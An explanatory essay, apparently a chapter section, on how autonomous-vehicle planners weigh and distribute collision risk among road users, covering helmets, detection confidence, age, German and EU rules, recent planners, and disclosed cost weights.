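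The other principles in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner would not protect the helmeted rider. That rider starts with the lower risk, so equalising the risks also means moving the car towards them. The principle of care for the worst-off favours any path that rules out the worst injury, which is the bareheaded rider's. In practice the planner would treat the two riders alike, but only because its injury formula has no input for helmets.

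Lin argues that targeting riders who wear helmets penalises them for acting responsibly and might encourage riders to go without. Few riders would probably do so, since they are much more likely to need a helmet in an ordinary fall than to meet a car making this calculation. But the penalty would be unfair even if no one changed their behaviour. Some might say that the bareheaded rider was reckless and should bear more of the risk. Lin replies that this also gives up on simply minimising harm, because it considers what people deserve.

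Ignoring the helmet raises total expected harm in this example from 0.023 to 0.026, an increase many people seem willing to accept. In a reader poll by the robotics site Robohub, 30% said that a car should not be able to detect helmets at all. Including those who preferred a random choice, 78% in effect opposed using some of the sensor data. Lin suggested that the car may have to avoid collecting the information, because people would ask why a car that had it did not use it to save a life.

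### People the car sees less clearly

Just as the helmet changed the estimate of harm, a planner's confidence that a person is there at all can change the estimate of risk. In this case, though, the people affected have done nothing to cause the change.

Imagine two pedestrians, one on each side of a narrow street. For each of them, the true probability of a collision is 0.02 and the harm would be 0.5, so each has a true risk of 0.010. The car's detector is 95% sure about the pedestrian on the left, who is standing in good light. It is only 70% sure about the one on the right, who is partly hidden by a parked van. If the planner multiplies each risk by the detector's confidence, it gets

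$$0.95 \times 0.010 = 0.0095 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.70 \times 0.010 = 0.0070.$$

Moving away from the left-hand pedestrian now lowers the planner's estimate of total risk by more than approaching the right-hand one raises it. Suppose a small shift to the right changes the collision probabilities from 2% each to 1.5% on the left and 2.6% on the right. The estimated total risk falls from 0.0165 to 0.0162, so the planner makes the shift. But the true total rises from 0.0200 to 0.0205, and the risk to the right-hand pedestrian, who is behind the van, rises by almost a third to 0.013.

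The planner's 30% discount is correct on average if 30% of the things that score 0.70 are really signposts and shadows. A car that gave every shadow as much room as a person would also put real people on the other side of the street at risk. But signposts and shadows don't benefit from extra room, so all the extra risk falls on the real people whom the car happened to be less sure about.

Which people get less room depends on the detector. The detectors in the earlier tests missed children far more often than adults. If they are also less confident about the children they do find, which would be unsurprising, a planner of this kind will give children less room than adults in the same place, even if it has no information about age. If the detector also gives children scores that are too low, so that, for example, 90% of child-sized detections with a score of 0.70 are real, the discount is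 too large on average. Engineers could correct the scores, but they would have to label children in their test data to discover the error.

Uncertainty about where someone will go makes a planner keep further away from them, unlike uncertainty about whether they exist, which makes it move closer. Suppose the car will pass two metres from where it expects a pedestrian to be. If the spread (the standard deviation) of the prediction is half a metre, the chance that the pedestrian will stray at least two metres towards the car is about 1 in 30,000. If it is one metre, the chance is about 1 in 44.

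Geisslinger and colleagues modelled only uncertainty about movement and assumed that the car had detected everyone. A real car faces uncertainty about both detection and movement. In an example from Goodall's 2016 article, a car estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead and a 70% chance that, if she is there, she will run into the road. Multiplying these gives a 63% chance that someone will run out.

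One remedy is to treat anything that scores above a modest confidence level, say 0.5, as certainly a person, with no discount. Both pedestrians in the example would then count as 0.010 and the car would stay in the middle, but it would sometimes slow down or move over for a signpost. The car could also slow down whenever it is unsure, which reduces both the chance of a collision and the severity of any injury, and gives the sensors time to get a clearer reading.

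### Frailty and age

Goodall quotes Leonard Evans's analysis of American crash records, which found that a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old in the same kind of crash, and that a woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age. A planner that leaves age out of its injury formula therefore underestimates how likely an older person is to die from a given impact.

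Suppose a car passes between two pedestrians, aged 20 and 70. A collision would have a 10% chance of killing the younger and a 30% chance of killing the older. A planner that ignores age keeps to the middle, with a 2% chance of hitting each. Their actual risks of death are then 0.2% and 0.6%, so the older person faces three times the risk even though the car treats them identically.

A planner that uses age steers the car closer to the younger person. If the chance of a collision becomes 3% for the younger person and 1% for the older one, each has a 0.003 risk of dying. The total risk falls from 0.008 to 0.006, so this path is safer overall and more equal. But the younger person's risk has risen from 0.002 to 0.003 because of their age, which is clearly disparate treatment. Leaving age out has a disparate impact on older people instead, so a manufacturer can't avoid both.

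If a planner uses age as an input, which age group it favours depends on what its objective measures. Suppose the younger pedestrian would lose 60 years of life by dying and the older would lose 15. Hitting the younger would then take an expected 6 years of life (10% of 60), and hitting the older 4.5 (30% of 15). A planner that minimised expected years lost would use the same data on frailty but steer towards the older person. Many people would probably choose that objective, since players of the Moral Machine strongly preferred to save the young. Goodall (2014) mentions a survey in which respondents also placed a lower value on the lives of older pedestrians. He argues in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* that using such values in a car would break the ethics code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which forbids age discrimination.

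Lin cites the same code in a case where a car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. He thinks age is as irrelevant there as race would be. Either victim would certainly die, so frailty makes no difference, and age could only be used to decide whose life is worth more. In the example with the two pedestrians, age is evidence of how badly each would be hurt. That is a better reason to use it, although the car would still give someone less room because they are young.

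A planner could protect frail people without estimating anyone's age by assuming that every pedestrian is as frail as a 70-year-old. The car would then drive more slowly near all of them and give them more space, so passengers' trips would take longer. This doesn't solve the case where the car has to pass between two people and can't slow down any further, but such cases are rare if the car has been driving cautiously.

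### Rules against weighing people

Germany was early to write rules on how self-driving cars divide risk. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) gave the transport ministry twenty of them. Rule 9 strictly forbids "any distinction based on personal features" (age, gender, and physical or mental constitution) when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not.

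The commission compares injury-minimising software to compulsory vaccination. A compulsory vaccine may harm a few people, but it is in everyone's interest beforehand, since nobody knows who will be harmed. Similarly, the software could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

The argument from ignorance works only if people don't know in advance which side of the trade-off they will be on. It fails for a motorcyclist who always wears a helmet, the owner of a small car, and a 20-year-old who walks to work, because they do know. They may still gain overall from safer cars, but not equally.

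Rule 9 would bar the planner in the last example from using age, even though using it would help the older person. "Physical constitution" seems to cover frailty itself, but it's less clear whether a helmet is a personal feature. The rule applies only to unavoidable accidents, while a separate rule says cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. So a car might be allowed to give an elderly pedestrian extra room on a quiet street but not in an emergency. Planners that work with probabilities have no sharp line between these situations, and the commission did not say how large a risk has to be before rule 9 applies.

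In 2021, the German parliament turned part of this into law by adding requirements for autonomous vehicles to the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm, with human life as the highest priority. If every option endangers human lives, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. Like rule 9, this restriction applies to unavoidable danger, so the statute leaves everyday decisions about spacing and speed largely to the manufacturer.

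The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) contains 20 recommendations from an independent group of experts. One is to redress inequalities in vulnerability, so that cars adapt to pedestrians and cyclists rather than the reverse. Another is to handle dilemmas through principles for distributing risk. On this view, a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash can be acceptable if it follows from the way the car distributes risk all the time, in pursuit of safety and of equality between kinds of road user.

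The German and European texts are compatible as long as the categories are broad, such as "pedestrian" and "car occupant". Geisslinger and colleagues relied on this when they fitted separate injury curves for people inside and outside vehicles but left out age and gender. The texts conflict in the case of an 80-year-old on foot, who is more vulnerable than other pedestrians because of the features that rule 9 excludes.

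### How much the trade-offs matter

Many engineers consider this discussion a distraction. They argue that deadly dilemmas are rare and that what matters is how many crashes the cars prevent. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan start from the same point: everyone agrees that autonomous cars should save lives. The first two German rules also put overall safety first.

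The argument for allowing self-driving cars on the road before correcting how they divide risk is strong, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose human drivers kill 500 people a year in each of two groups. Self-driving cars would halve that to 250 in each group, but their planner shifts some risk between the groups, so the actual figures are 270 and 230. Both groups are still far safer than before. Keeping the cars off the road until someone corrected the planner would lead to 500 more deaths a year, all to avoid shifting 20 deaths from one group to the other.

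That is a good argument against delaying the cars, but it doesn't show that the weights are unimportant. The 20 extra people who die in one group would have had good reason to want the planner corrected. A manufacturer can do that and still release a safer car, often with little loss of total safety.

Goodall answers that small differences add up. If software places a car slightly too close to one kind of road user, the imbalance eventually shows up in crashes. Suppose a planner raises such a person's chance of being hit by one in 100 million each time a car passes. No one could notice that in a lifetime of trips, but a national fleet that passes such people ten billion times a year would hit 100 more of them each year. A human driver with the same habit would affect only the people that driver passes, and the next driver might have the opposite habit.

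### Newer planners

Some recent research refines the estimate of risk, and some uses that estimate to train a driving system.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that a manoeuvre can be risky for one person and safe for another. A car may detect that it can pull in front of a slower vehicle, while the slower driver doesn't know it is coming because it was in his blind spot. Their planner therefore estimates two risks for each encounter, one from the car's point of view and one from the other road user's. It can minimise the first, the second or the average of both.

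In 683 simulated scenarios, minimising the average risk raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with a planner that considered only the car's point of view, but lowered the risk for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Considering only the others' points of view gave the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the car. The car merged into a narrow gap when others could predict its behaviour well, and waited for a larger one when they could not.

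The researchers had to set other people's uncertainty by hand, since models of what people expect a car to do are still at an early stage. A deployed version would have to estimate who had noticed the car, and if its estimates were poor for some people, such as those who are blind, it would drive with too little caution around them. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner ignores the difference in how severe a collision is for each side. That seems wrong, because the planner's injury formula gives the pedestrian and the car separate values of $\Delta v$. Their claim that the planner considers only the car's own uncertainty is better supported. They also mention a published criticism that some of the planner's ethical principles are taken out of context and can conflict with each other.

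Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used Geisslinger and colleagues' idea of risk to train a driver by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. The software earns rewards for driving well, $J(\pi)$, and runs up a cost for the risk it creates, $D(\pi)$, where $\pi$ is its way of driving. Training looks for the highest reward that keeps the cost under a limit $\eta$:

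$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\big[J(\pi) - \lambda\,(D(\pi) - \eta)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes risk. It rises when the software exceeds the risk limit and falls when the software is below it. Because dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, the researchers made the software revisit them more often than they occurred. They report less risk than with the methods they compared it to, with no loss in driving performance. However, they gave the simulated car the recorded paths of pedestrians and cyclists with some random noise added, so it had more information about where people were about to go than a real car would.

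In a planner like the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, anyone can read the weight on equality and change it. In a trained network, the weight given to risk has shaped millions of connections and is no longer stored as a single number. An engineer would have to test the network to learn how it trades a cyclist's safety against a passenger's. Goodall warned in 2014 that a manufacturer could hide a bias towards its own passengers in a neural network.

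### What companies disclose

Outsiders know very little about the weights in cars that already carry passengers. The best public evidence is a pair of patents that Google obtained in 2014 and 2015, before its self-driving project became Waymo. One describes the car that keeps away from the truck. In the other, a car is waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light, and it has to work out whether a better view is worth the risk of changing lanes. The patent lists example costs, some of which Goodall reproduces:

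| Bad event | Cost if it happens | Probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Being hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Being hit from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Being hit by a large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Losing the camera's current view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Being in the wrong place for a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

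The system rates hitting a pedestrian as five times as bad as being hit by an oncoming vehicle, and it treats all pedestrians alike. But it also weighs each harm by its probability, and hitting a pedestrian is so unlikely that this risk counts no more than the risk of losing a camera view. The inconvenience of a missed turn counts nearly eight times as much as all four collision risks combined. Goodall cautions that these numbers are only examples and may not resemble those in any real car, and that Google may never have used such a system.

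Even full disclosure of the weights would not settle which ones are right. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) proposes building society's preferences into the objective. That would make the choice more democratic, but people can express preferences that anti-discrimination rules forbid. Survey respondents, for example, valued older pedestrians less.

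Cars whose networks turn sensor data directly into steering may have no list of weights to publish. Regulators could instead look at who gets hurt, but that takes a long time. Goodall cites a calculation that a self-driving car would have to cover 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it kills less often than human drivers do. Finding out whether it endangers one group of pedestrians more than another would take far more driving, because each group accounts for only a fraction of the deaths.
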